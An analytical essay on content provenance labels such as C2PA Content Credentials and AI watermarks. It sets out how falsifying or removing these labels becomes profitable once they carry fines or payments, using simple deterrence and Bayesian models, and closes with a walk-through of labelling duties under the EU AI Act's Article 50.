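# What happens to provenance labels once they carry legal or financial consequences

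## What provenance labels record and how they can be falsified

A provenance label is a visible or machine-readable mark that states where a picture, recording or text came from or how it was made. Examples include the words "AI-generated" under a picture on a social network and a block of signed data, stored inside a photograph, that most viewers never open. Demand for these labels grew as generative AI made convincing fakes easy to produce, and legislators have started to require them. According to Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, the transparency duties of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both took effect on 2 August 2026. (Katz heads policy at Encypher, a firm that builds provenance infrastructure, and favours the laws.) When a label can expose someone to a fine or win them a dispute, people have a reason to remove or fake it.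 How well they succeed depends on the kind of label.

Four kinds of provenance label are in wide use. Signed metadata is descriptive information attached to a file with a digital signature that makes later changes detectable. The leading standard, whose labels are called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 300 members. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an item's pixels, sound or word choices that a program called a detector can read. In fingerprinting, a program computes a short code from how a picture looks or a recording sounds, without adding anything to the item, and searches a database for a close match. Visible notices are captions and logos that people can perceive without a tool.

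Visible notices are the easiest labels to understand and to falsify, since anyone with image-editing software can remove or add one. Unsigned metadata, such as the Exif fields in which cameras record date and settings, is only slightly harder to falsify. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, notes that a malicious user can delete an "AI-generated" tag or set it to "false". Fingerprints are codes kept in a database outside the file, so editing the file doesn't change the stored code, but they work only if someone computed and stored the code beforehand. They also match approximately by design, so two different pictures can share a code. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, concluded that fingerprinting cannot give high-confidence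 results, though investigators can use it for leads that a person then checks.

### One photograph, from shutter to check

In the worked example in C2PA's January 2026 specification (C2PA, 2026), a camera or phone that supports the standard takes a photograph and immediately builds a manifest, the block of signed metadata known publicly as a Content Credential. The manifest has three parts. Its assertions are statements about the item, such as the camera's details and a thumbnail of the image. The claim lists those assertions and connects them to a signer, and the claim signature seals the manifest. In a plain-language companion to the specification, C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions, two of which are compulsory. One records actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to this particular file.

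The hard binding uses a hash, a short string that software calculates from the file's data. The same data always give the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a different one, so a manifest containing this photograph's hash fits only this photograph. The camera then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the claim since. A certificate from a certification authority links the public key to a named signer.

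If someone later edits the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own manifest describing the changes. Katz explains that the program hashes the earlier manifest and includes that hash in the new one before signing it, so a later attempt to rewrite the photograph's history will be detectable.

To check a label, software looks for a signed manifest in the file, tests the signature and the signer's certificate, then recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Under the specification, a manifest is well-formed if it follows the format's rules. It is valid if the signature also holds, nobody has changed the manifest, and the certificate was in date and not revoked. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list.

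That last condition matters because anybody can generate a key and sign anything with it. C2PA's official trust list names certification authorities, not cameras or photographers. Under the rules in C2PA's *FAQs*, those authorities issue signing certificates only for products that have passed its conformance programme, and each certificate carries an assurance level reflecting how much scrutiny the product received. Checking tools may also consult other lists, so two tools can disagree about one file. According to the *Trust lists* page of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, an older interim list stopped taking new entries on 1 January 2026, but the public Verify tool still relied on it instead of the official one.

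Authorities can also revoke a certificate, for instance after its key is stolen, and verifiers should then stop accepting it. Fritz, who finished the study in October 2025, objected that the specification let expired and even revoked certificates pass. The January 2026 version requires the certificate to be in date and unrevoked at the time of signing. A time-stamp from an independent authority can establish that time, so an old photograph stays valid after its certificate expires, which is useful for archives. The rule gives less protection against key theft, because signatures a thief made before the theft was discovered may also have genuine time-stamps.

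A valid signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. C2PA acknowledges in both documents that its checks cover form, integrity and the signer's identity, and that viewers decide for themselves what to believe. Yet its FAQs also say that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. That is true of altering a signed manifest without detection, or signing with a company's key without possessing it, but someone who can use a working key can still sign a false statement.

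Young and colleagues explain why provenance manifests are easier to falsify on a personal computer than on a company's servers. When a company generates and signs a picture on its own servers, outsiders normally can't reach the software or the key. The owner of a personal computer has administrator rights and can modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop a key from leaving the machine but does little to stop the wrong program from using it. Phones offer more protection because Android and iOS can report whether an app is running unmodified. The researchers affirm that a manifest's contents are accurate, and not just unaltered, only when Microsoft itself has generated and signed the item online. Microsoft is vouching for itself here, though the reasoning about servers would apply to any careful operator.

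### How a watermark detector reaches a result

Fritz describes a watermarking system as having three components: an embedder, a secret key and a detector. The embedder makes small changes to the item in a pattern that the key determines, and the detector uses the same key or a related one to look for that pattern. Google's SynthID is the best-documented large example. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an embedder that works on the finished picture and can therefore be used with any image generator. Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

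Watermark detection, unlike signature checking, is a matter of degree. The detector scores how strongly an item shows the watermark pattern, and the operator treats anything above a chosen threshold as marked. An ordinary photograph can score a little by chance, and heavy compression lowers a marked picture's score, so the scores of marked and unmarked items can overlap. An unmarked item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a marked item that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

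Engineers usually set the false-positive rate first, then report the share of marked items the detector catches at that rate. Gowal and colleagues calibrated each system in their comparison to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one unmarked picture in a thousand. They also say the operator must decide whether the detector should abstain when a score is doubtful, instead of answering yes or no.

When a detector wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how rare marked pictures are. Suppose a platform scans a million pictures, 10,000 of which carry the watermark, and the detector catches 95% of those. It correctly flags 9,500 pictures and wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 unmarked ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 1,000 of the million carry the watermark, the detector makes 950 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. A platform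 that penalised uploaders based on the flag alone would then be wrong more than half the time.

The false-positive rate also measures only accidental errors, not how often the detector will err when someone sets out to fool it. Fritz notes that a watermark that tolerates small edits may also accept slightly altered content as valid, so robustness weakens protection against fakes. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn about the watermark from a public detector's results, and they recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before any public release.

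A watermark can hold an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online store, so the manifest survives even if the file loses its own copy. C2PA calls the result a durable Content Credential. Young and colleagues worked through 60 possible combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks and found that 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still had a manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. One of the most common cases falls short of this standard. When a platform has resized a picture, the watermark may well survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The researchers would not show that result to the general public, who might trust it too much.

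### Five ways to falsify a label

Young and colleagues sort attacks largely by purpose, with removal in one class and all false attribution in another. Working out who gains from an attack requires finer divisions, because the attacks need different kinds of access and leave different traces.

Removal means destroying or detaching a label so that a check finds nothing. For example, a landlord might advertise a flat with an AI-generated picture of the kitchen and delete the picture's provenance manifest before posting it.

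Forgery means producing a label that passes its check although the issuer never issued it. Forging a visible mark takes no skill. Anyone can paste the "cr" icon of Content Credentials onto a picture that has no such credentials, and the picture will pass the only check a casual viewer makes. Forging a manifest's signature without the key is infeasible. Watermarks fall between these two in difficulty, and Fritz reports that attackers can often imitate one without the secret key.

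A transplant moves a genuine label from the item it belongs to onto another item. Suppose a rival takes the watermark from an AI-generated picture and puts it into a press photographer's real photograph. The detector then finds a genuine watermark in a photograph that AI did not generate. Research papers often call this forgery too. Young and colleagues do so in a footnote that describes moving a watermark between items as difficult but possible, and Fritz defines forgery broadly enough to cover it.

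A transplanted label has an issuer who may hold a record of the original item, and anyone who can compare that record with the suspect item will see the mismatch. By contrast, a forged label may have no record behind it. A manifest's hard binding exposes a simple transplant because the hash will not match the new file. This protection is weaker when a checker uses a watermark to look up the manifest. A critical post on the technical blog Low Entropy argues that someone could copy a watermark, together with the original's C2PA assertions, to entirely different content. To catch this, the checker would also have to compare hashes.

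In a false issue, someone uses a genuine tool or key to sign a statement that is untrue or leaves out something important. Katz gives the example of pointing a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. The camera did capture that image, but the signature doesn't record that the image was on a screen. Signing with a stolen key is also a false issue, because the key is genuine.

Laundering means passing an item through a legitimate tool so that an accurate label leads people to a false conclusion. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI editor to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The editor correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a website shortens this to "AI-generated", and viewers dismiss a real event as fake.

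### Why a missing label proves little

When a check finds no label, someone may have removed it, but much more often the file never had one. Young and colleagues expect most checks to find no label until adoption spreads. In Katz's account of August 2026, the image generator Midjourney embedded no manifest and Apple had not committed to the standard. Older cameras write no manifest either, and malicious users of open-source AI models have no reason to add one. A watermark detector recognises only the marks of the system it serves, so a negative result from Google's detector does not rule out that another company's generator made the picture.

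Labels also disappear without anyone intending it. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt its manifests during distribution. A social network that resizes or recompresses an upload changes the data, which breaks the hard binding even when the picture looks the same. Other services discard metadata to protect privacy or save space. Fritz says that C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the media file, whereas C2PA says in its FAQs that the increase is negligible for most files. Both can be right, since 10 kilobytes add little to a video but may double the size of a thumbnail.

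A missing label is weak evidence about whether a picture is AI-made. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of AI-made pictures and 5% of camera photographs reach viewers with a readable label. A label is then missing from 90% of the AI-made pictures and 95% of the photographs, so finding none multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by about 0.95, which barely changes them. Katz, an advocate of labelling, accepts that a missing manifest "proves little by itself".

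A missing label is informative when there was good reason to expect one. If a news agency signs 99% of its pictures and publishes them with the manifests intact, an unsigned picture under the agency's name deserves suspicion, because it is much more likely to lack a signature if it came from an impostor.

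## How liability and protection change who gains from tampering

A provenance label that carries consequences can harm or benefit the person whose item bears it. A liability label exposes that person to a duty, a cost or a sanction. An "AI-generated" label does this when a platform pays less for AI-made videos, or when an authority fines landlords who advertise with generated pictures. A protection label gives the person money, credibility or a legal defence. A camera signature does this when an insurer pays claims only if the photographs of the damage are signed.

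Liability labels and protection labels each give the bearer and the bearer's opponents opposite motives, which yields four predictions. The bearer of a liability label gains by removing it, so the landlord with the AI-generated kitchen deletes the manifest. An opponent gains by attaching one to the bearer's item. For example, a rival could transplant an AI watermark into a press photographer's real picture, or run the picture through an AI editor, and then accuse the photographer of passing off AI work. Someone who wants a protection label gains by forging it, transplanting it or getting it falsely issued, for instance by pointing a signing camera at a generated image of a flooded cellar. An opponent gains by removing it. A factory owner whose waste pipe appears in a signed photograph benefits if circulating copies have lost the signature, because the owner can then call the picture a fake.

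These predictions are about what people gain from tampering, not how often they do it, and they could be wrong. Legal or financial consequences would not be driving the tampering if creators who lose income from AI labels removed them no more often than creators who lose nothing, or if false camera signatures were as common in holiday albums as in insurance claims.

Watermark designers have mostly considered tampering by the bearer. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, observe that a traditional watermark, which vouches for an item, should be hard to forge, while a watermark on AI content should be hard to remove. These properties guard against a bearer adding a false mark of authenticity or removing an AI watermark. But making an AI watermark hard to remove doesn't stop a rival from adding one to someone else's photograph, and Fritz found that a watermark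 that tolerates editing is easier to fake.

### One AI label, three positions

Suppose someone posts a video of a city councillor accepting an envelope of cash, and the video carries an AI label. The label has a different value to each person it affects.

| Person | What the AI label is to them | What depends on it | Tampering that would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster | A liability | The platform may take the video down, or an authority may fine the poster | Removing the label |
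| The councillor | A defence | The label supports the councillor's claim that the event never happened | Adding an AI label, if the video is real and has none |
| A regulator | Evidence | The label may identify the system that made the video and when | None; the regulator loses if anybody removes or moves the label |

An AI label on an incriminating recording helps a guilty councillor as much as an innocent one. If the recording is genuine, the councillor has the same motive as an opponent of the person who posted it to discredit it with a false label. For the regulator, the details inside the label matter more than the words "AI-generated". Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, list what California's law requires in a hidden label: the provider's name, the version of the AI system, the date and time, and a unique identifier. If someone removes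 the label, an investigator loses the lead to the provider's records. If someone replaces it with a label copied from other content, the investigator is sent to the wrong record.

An AI label can also be a liability to people who have posted nothing false. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) describes and criticises how platforms turn a watermark into a visible tag on work that a person and a model made together, and how readers then take the tag as a sign that the content is inaccurate or deceptive. A researcher who used AI to draw an accurate chart therefore has some reason to remove the label, even with no intent to deceive anyone about the facts.

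### When tampering pays

Standing to gain from a change doesn't make it worth attempting. A simple rule is that tampering pays when

V > c + qF

where V is the value of changing the label, c the cost of doing it, q the chance that someone catches and penalises the tamperer, and F the size of the penalty.

The rule is a simplified form of one Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment*, his 1968 paper on the economics of law enforcement. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as qU(Y − F) + (1 − q)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − qF. Replacing Y with V − c and assuming that the honest alternative brings nothing extra gives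 the rule above.

Suppose a creator expects a sponsored video to earn €200 more without its AI label, removing the label takes €1 worth of effort, and the penalty is €5,000. If the chance of a penalty is 1%, the expected penalty is €50 and the creator gains €149 on average. Tampering stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty reaches about 4%, because the expected penalty is then about €199. If the penalty were €10,000, that threshold would be about 2%. Actual penalties differ enormously between laws and platforms.

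In this version the creator keeps the €200 even if caught. If the platform also takes the money back, F is €5,200 and the threshold falls slightly, to 3.8%. Here q is the chance that a removal is penalised, not the accuracy of a detector. Suppose a platform checks 5% of uploads, detects 80% of the removals among them, and penalises half of the people it catches. Then q is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2%, and the creator still gains €99 on average. The creator decides based on their own guess at q, which may be far from the true value.

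V can also include more than the income lost to the label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts, some with AI labels. Seeing labels on some images made viewers rate the unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic, by about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. Someone who removes a label therefore avoids the lower rating given to labelled images and also gains a slightly higher one because other people have left their labels on.

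Becker's formula also helps in choosing whether to raise the penalty or the chance of catching people. A 10% rise in either deters a risk-neutral person equally. Someone who enjoys risk responds more to a rise in the chance, and someone who avoids risk responds more to a rise in the penalty. Becker cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which implies that offenders generally like risk. Nobody knows whether this also holds for people who edit metadata, but the estimates are a reason not to rely on a large fine that is rarely imposed.

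The same rule applies to an opponent, but with different values. Someone who plants an AI watermark in a competitor's picture gains whatever the competitor's loss is worth to them. Suspicion is likely to fall first on the competitor, who has the obvious motive for lying about AI use, and this lowers q, the planter's chance of being caught. Heavier fines on the bearers of falsified labels don't deter opponents and may even encourage them, because they increase the value of getting a bearer into trouble.

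### What a signature proves once payment depends on it

Consequences also change how strongly a label indicates that a photograph is authentic. Imagine that an insurer receives 1,000 photographs of damage, of which 900 are authentic and 100 fabricated. At first the insurer doesn't require signatures, but many honest policyholders happen to own phones that sign pictures, so 60% of the authentic photographs have a camera signature, compared with 1% of the fabricated ones. Then the insurer announces that it will pay only on signed photographs. Honest policyholders borrow a signing phone or turn the feature on, and the signed share of authentic photographs rises to 95%. Some fraudsters learn to get valid signatures issued for fabricated photographs, and the signed share of those rises to 20%.

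| | Signature optional | Payment requires a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic photographs with a signature | 540 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Fabricated photographs with a signature | 1 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Fabricated share of signed photographs | 1 of 541 (0.2%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Fabricated share of unsigned photographs | 99 of 459 (22%) | 80 of 125 (64%) |

Before the rule, a signature multiplied the odds that a photograph was authentic by 60. Now it multiplies them by 4.75, although the cameras and the cryptography are the same. A missing signature has become much stronger evidence of fabrication, multiplying the odds by 16 instead of about 2.5.

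The insurer may still benefit from its rule. If it used to pay every claim, it paid out on 100 fabricated photographs and now pays on 20. The rule hurts the 45 honest policyholders whose photographs remain unsigned, perhaps because their phones are old or a messaging app stripped the signature, and who now look like probable fraudsters. Attaching money to a signature does not always make it weaker evidence. The effect depends on whether the reward increases signing proportionally more among fraudsters than among honest people. In the example, signing rises twentyfold among fraudsters and by little more than half among honest people, so a signature becomes weaker evidence. If the share of fraudsters who sign had stayed at 1%, only one in 856 signed photographs would be fabricated, and a signature would be slightly stronger evidence than before.

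*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the same effect on unsigned items for political recordings. It covers the "liar's dividend", Chesney and Citron's 2019 term for how easily a person can dismiss a real recording as a fake once fakes are common. In the model, a voter sees an unsigned recording that has passed a detector and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that it is genuine. The liar's dividend is one minus that chance.

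The same effect appears with a made-up detector that misses one fake in ten and wrongly flags one genuine recording in twenty. Of 1,000 recordings, let 300 be fake. If nobody signs, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes is genuine 96% of the time. If people sign 90% of genuine recordings, only 70 genuine ones remain unsigned. About 67 of them pass, alongside the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes is genuine only 69% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* arrives at 69% for the same share of fakes and the same rate of signing, and describes the loss as a penalty for not signing. The penalty falls on someone who films a politician on an old phone, and also on anyone whose opponent removes the signature, so removal becomes more rewarding as signing spreads. The model assumes, however, that a fabricator cannot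 forge a manifest, and it leaves signed recordings with no liar's dividend. It therefore excludes the insurer's 20 signed fabrications.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general model of people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how good they are at gaming the measure used to judge them. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do. In the insurer's case, a signature is at first a sign that the claimant owns a certain phone and took an ordinary picture with it. Later it becomes partly a sign that the claimant knows how to get a signature.

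Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see an action can leave the existing observers worse informed. The same can happen when many industries share a provenance standard. If insurers start paying claims based on camera signatures, they create a market for false ones. The signatures then become weaker evidence for a newspaper picture editor who already relied on them, even though the newspaper attached no new consequence to them.

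Making a provenance label more reliable may not make it more informative. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models an observer who tries to tell good types from bad by watching a noisy public signal. If the signal is very precise, bad types gain so much from imitating good ones that the observer learns little from it, and adding some noise can leave the observer better off. The result holds only under certain conditions, and it concerns a performance measure that people can manipulate over time, not a one-off signature.

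### Models of creators, sellers and AI companies

The most detailed model of AI labelling, in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), covers failure to disclose AI use, which is closely related to removing a label. Each creator on a platform publishes one item and can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. AI lowers production costs and may raise or lower quality. Viewers value a disclosed AI work at only a fraction of its quality, and the fraction varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform's detector is right more than half the time but not always. When it exposes a creator who concealed AI use, viewers discount the work further for the breach of trust and the platform imposes a penalty.

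Rearranging their formulas shows that concealing beats disclosing when

v(1 − f) > β[v(1 − fk) + p]

Here v is the quality of the AI work, f the fraction of its value that viewers still see after disclosure, β the detector's accuracy, k the fraction that remains after the breach of trust, and p the penalty. This is the rule V > c + qF in different notation. The left side is the value the label takes away, β is the chance of exposure, and the bracket is the total loss from exposure, which includes the gain itself, the lost trust and the penalty. The model gives concealment no cost of its own, so c is zero.

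Creators fall into up to three groups. Those with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, because exposure would ruin the work. Those with tolerant audiences disclose their use of AI, because the label does them little harm. Those in between conceal it. Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a commission of 30%, a detector that is right 60% of the time, a k of 0.8, and a human-made item that earns 1 and costs 0.5 to make. If we also assume that AI work is 1.4 times as engaging as human work and costs 60% less, the formulas imply that with no penalty, 2% of creators avoid AI, 75% conceal it and 23% disclose it. The platform earns most by setting the penalty at 0.37, which changes the shares to 35%, 11% and 54%. A penalty of about 0.44 would end concealment, but more creators would give up AI and the platform would earn slightly less, so it tolerates some hidden AI use.

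In the model, the platform controls q and F and also profits from the content. When AI work becomes valuable enough, the platform's best penalty is zero, and a more accurate detector lowers its profit, so it has little reason to build one. Wu and colleagues find that a disclosure rule always makes AI use more transparent and always lowers creators' total earnings, and that a platform adopts one voluntarily only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. A law that compels disclosure changes who sets the penalty, but a platform that still runs the detector still has an incentive to let violations go undetected.

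The model can't be used to predict tampering by opponents. It assumes that a creator whose human-made work gets a false AI label can appeal for free and always win, so nobody could hurt a rival by getting an AI label onto the rival's work. The prediction about planted liability labels depends on appeals being slow, costly or unreliable.

For protection labels, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) gives a condition under which a "human-made" label stays credible. The cost to an AI producer of falsely claiming human origin must exceed the premium that buyers pay for human work, and that premium must exceed what an honest maker spends on proving human origin. If the premium is €30, proof costs €5 and a false claim costs €40 in expected penalties and lost reputation, honest makers use the label and AI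 producers don't. If the premium rises to €50, false claims become profitable.

McGurk and Khachaturov expect that as AI spreads, human work will become scarcer and its premium will rise, while better imitation will make false claims cheaper. The label therefore becomes a more attractive target unless verification improves at the same pace. They take some comfort in the fact that a human-made label on AI goods would always be false. But buyers see only the label, and a false one can bring in the premium for as long as nobody checks.

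*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market where sellers can grade their own goods or pay a third party to certify them. A dishonest self-declaration damages a seller's reputation, while a certificate costs money up front. When the value at stake is small, the threat to reputation keeps low-quality sellers from grading themselves highly. Above a certain value, which depends on the seller's reputation, some of them start lying. Self-declaration then no longer separates good sellers from bad, and honest sellers need the certificate. By the same reasoning, a self-declared "no AI used" line may be trustworthy on a hobbyist's page but worthless in a €50,000 art competition.

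The closest formal studies of opponents who remove a protection label concern AI models themselves. An owner can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to secret inputs, called triggers, and later use those responses to prove that someone has stolen it. In *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker* (2025), the owner chooses how strongly to embed the mark and the thief chooses how hard to attack it. Each side's payoff is its reward minus a fixed cost and a cost proportional to effort. Attacking harder also damages the stolen model, which limits how far a thief will go. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025), the owner moves first and keeps the triggers secret, so the thief attacks without knowing exactly what to erase. Both games give the tamperer a reason to preserve the item's quality, but a propagandist may be content with a grainy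 video, and the factory owner prefers a worse copy of the photograph.

AI companies' own incentives can weaken a label before any user tampers with it. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) observes that the company that pays for a watermark may not be the one that benefits from checking it, and that users who dislike the mark can move to a competitor without one. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) concludes that companies will tend towards symbolic compliance unless enforceable standards, audits and penalties bind all of them. A company that marks its output as weakly as the law allows lowers c for anyone who later wants to remove the mark.

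Another way to reduce tampering is to attach fewer consequences to the label. Susser and colleagues would use watermarks mainly to estimate how much AI content a music service or a preprint archive holds, as epidemiologists test wastewater to follow a disease through a town. If individual uploads bring no penalty, the people who post them have little reason to remove the mark. But then nobody can use the mark to settle a particular dispute. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), a theoretical study of people who spend resources to prove their quality, finds a related trade-off, in which lowering the stakes reduces both that spending and the benefits it brings them.

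### Accident, habit and politics

Most labels go missing without anyone deciding to remove them, whereas the argument so far has covered only deliberate tampering. Suppose users upload 100,000 labelled AI pictures, the platform's own processing strips 60,000 of the labels, and posters deliberately remove another 1,000. Tampering would then account for less than 2% of the missing labels. An authority that fined everyone whose picture had lost its label would mostly fine people who had not removed it.

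This objection limits what anyone can infer from a missing label, but it doesn't undermine the four predictions, because they concern who gains from a change, not what causes most changes. Accidental loss does lower V, since there is no point in removing a label that the platform will remove anyway, and it lowers q, since a deliberate remover can blame the platform. It also lets opponents of a protection label get what they want without tampering. The factory owner need only wait for the signed photograph to pass through a service that discards the signature. Susser and colleagues argue that to deter removal, checkers would have to treat missing metadata as grounds for suspicion, so every item, AI-made or not, would need metadata that survives every service it passes through.

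Habit is a stronger objection. Most people accept whatever their software does and never look at a manifest or alter one. The rule can account for this if c includes attention and know-how. If learning to remove a label takes €500 worth of time, nobody will do it for one picture worth €200, but someone who posts 1,000 pictures a month spreads that cost to 50 cents a picture within the first month. Tampering should therefore cluster among people who handle many items or have a great deal riding on one, such as content farms, professional fraudsters and parties to a lawsuit. For everyone else, the software's defaults should decide whether labels survive. If an editing app discards labels, its users will remove them even with no motive to do so.

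People who want no label can also use an open-source model that adds none, which is easier than removing one. Chandra (2024) suggested in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* that labels might discourage malicious users from choosing the tools that apply them. In Becker's terms, people compare tampering with their next-best activity. If an unmarked generator is nearly as good and costs a few cents more, few people will bother to attack a watermark. A survey that counted only removed marks would then miss much of the evasion that labelling causes.

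For many posters V may also be close to zero. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube says that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility for advertising income, and Spotify says that it does not rank tracks lower for responsible disclosure. These are the companies' own statements and don't cover how audiences react. The experimental evidence on audience reactions is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had little effect on people's wider views, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found labelled policy messages about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. On this evidence, removing an AI label gains little for a campaigner who only wants to persuade, but more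 for a seller whose buyers care about accuracy.

Political tampering fits the rule worst. A foreign propaganda agency has no advertising income to lose, and a regulator can't collect a fine from it, so qF is near zero however large F is. Assigning the agency a very high political V just to fit what happened would not explain the tampering. The predicted direction of tampering is still testable. An agency should want a false camera signature on its fabrications and an AI label on genuine footage of its own side's abuses. It may not bother to remove AI labels from its fakes because, as Lisinska and Castro argue, many viewers overlook or misunderstand labels and can be misled anyway.

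Some political actors want to weaken trust in media generally, rather than to protect or discredit a particular item. Chandra describes people who use AI images this way, especially in wartime, and cites the generated pictures of Israeli crowds and Gazan children that spread, rarely with labels, after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Any falsified label serves that aim once the public learns of it, whether it is a forged signature or an AI tag on a real photograph. The four predictions do not indicate which labels such people would attack.

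## Laws and platform rules that attach consequences to labels

Governments that regulate AI labels mostly penalize missing labels. They place the duty on companies that build AI systems or use them professionally, and rarely on people who edit and share files afterwards. Someone who removes a label, or falsely adds one to a rival's photograph, may therefore break no labelling law, although other laws can still apply if fraud or libel follows.

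### Who must label under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act divides labeling duties between providers and deployers. Providers, the companies or other bodies that put an AI system on the market or into use under their own name, must put a machine-readable mark on what their systems produce and give people a way to detect it. Deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, must tell viewers or listeners when content is a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

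The European Commission interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. People must be able to see or hear a deployer's label without a special tool, so the provider's hidden watermark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty.

If a landlord advertises a flat with an AI-generated picture of its kitchen, the picture is probably a deep fake, because it resembles an existing place and a flat-hunter would take it for a photograph. A landlord who lets flats as a business must therefore put a visible label on it. Article 50 contains no rule against deleting the manifest, but leaving off the visible label breaks the law whether or not the manifest is intact.

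People who make deep fakes in a purely personal capacity have no legal duty to label them, even if they post them on social media. But the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so a hobbyist who joins a platform's revenue-sharing scheme probably does have that duty.

Platforms that only distribute what others made are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them, among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

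The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, but text published after that date does, even if it was written earlier. A deep fake's creation date can therefore determine whether its deployer must label it, and the time-stamp in a signed manifest is an obvious way to prove that date. A deployer with an unlabelled deep fake made in September has a reason to delete the manifest and claim that the picture was made in July.

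National market surveillance authorities impose the fines, as does the EU's AI Office for systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. They can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and a design studio with a turnover of €400,000 at most €12,000. If the studio gains €200 by leaving off a label and risks nothing but the fine, even the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of paying it exceeds about 1.7%. Authorities must also keep fines proportionate and consider whether the omission was deliberate, so a first offender would probably pay much less, and the chance of a fine would have to be higher to deter it.

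Anybody can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, so a rival who plants an AI watermark in a press photographer's real picture can report the photographer for failing to label it. The photographer has broken no rule, since AI didn't make the picture, but may have to persuade an official of that. The Act has no penalty for planting the watermark. The Commission notes that labelling content doesn't by itself make someone a deployer, so pasting an "AI" icon onto a genuine photograph falls outside Article 50. A rival who runs the photograph through an AI editor and posts the result with a label may have done what the Act requires of people who alter pictures with AI.

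### Two exemptions and what they do to a missing label

Providers need not mark output where the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The test is whether the change affects the item's meaning, style or intent. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include spell-checking, translation, noise reduction, small crops, red-eye removal and blurring faces. Some are more extensive, such as deleting a background or turning a black-and-white picture into colour. If providers use this exemption, fewer lightly edited photographs will carry an AI label that misleads viewers. But the exemption is optional, so a cautious company may mark everything.

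For text, the Act exempts deployers if a person has reviewed the content or an editor has controlled it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's interpretation, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, or a quick approval without engaging with the substance doesn't count. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption lapses.

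Under these conditions, a newspaper can publish an AI-written summary of a council meeting without a label if an editor has properly checked it, but an AI-written book on climate change needs a label if nobody competent has reviewed it. Readers therefore can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text, since it may mean only that a named publisher has accepted responsibility for it.

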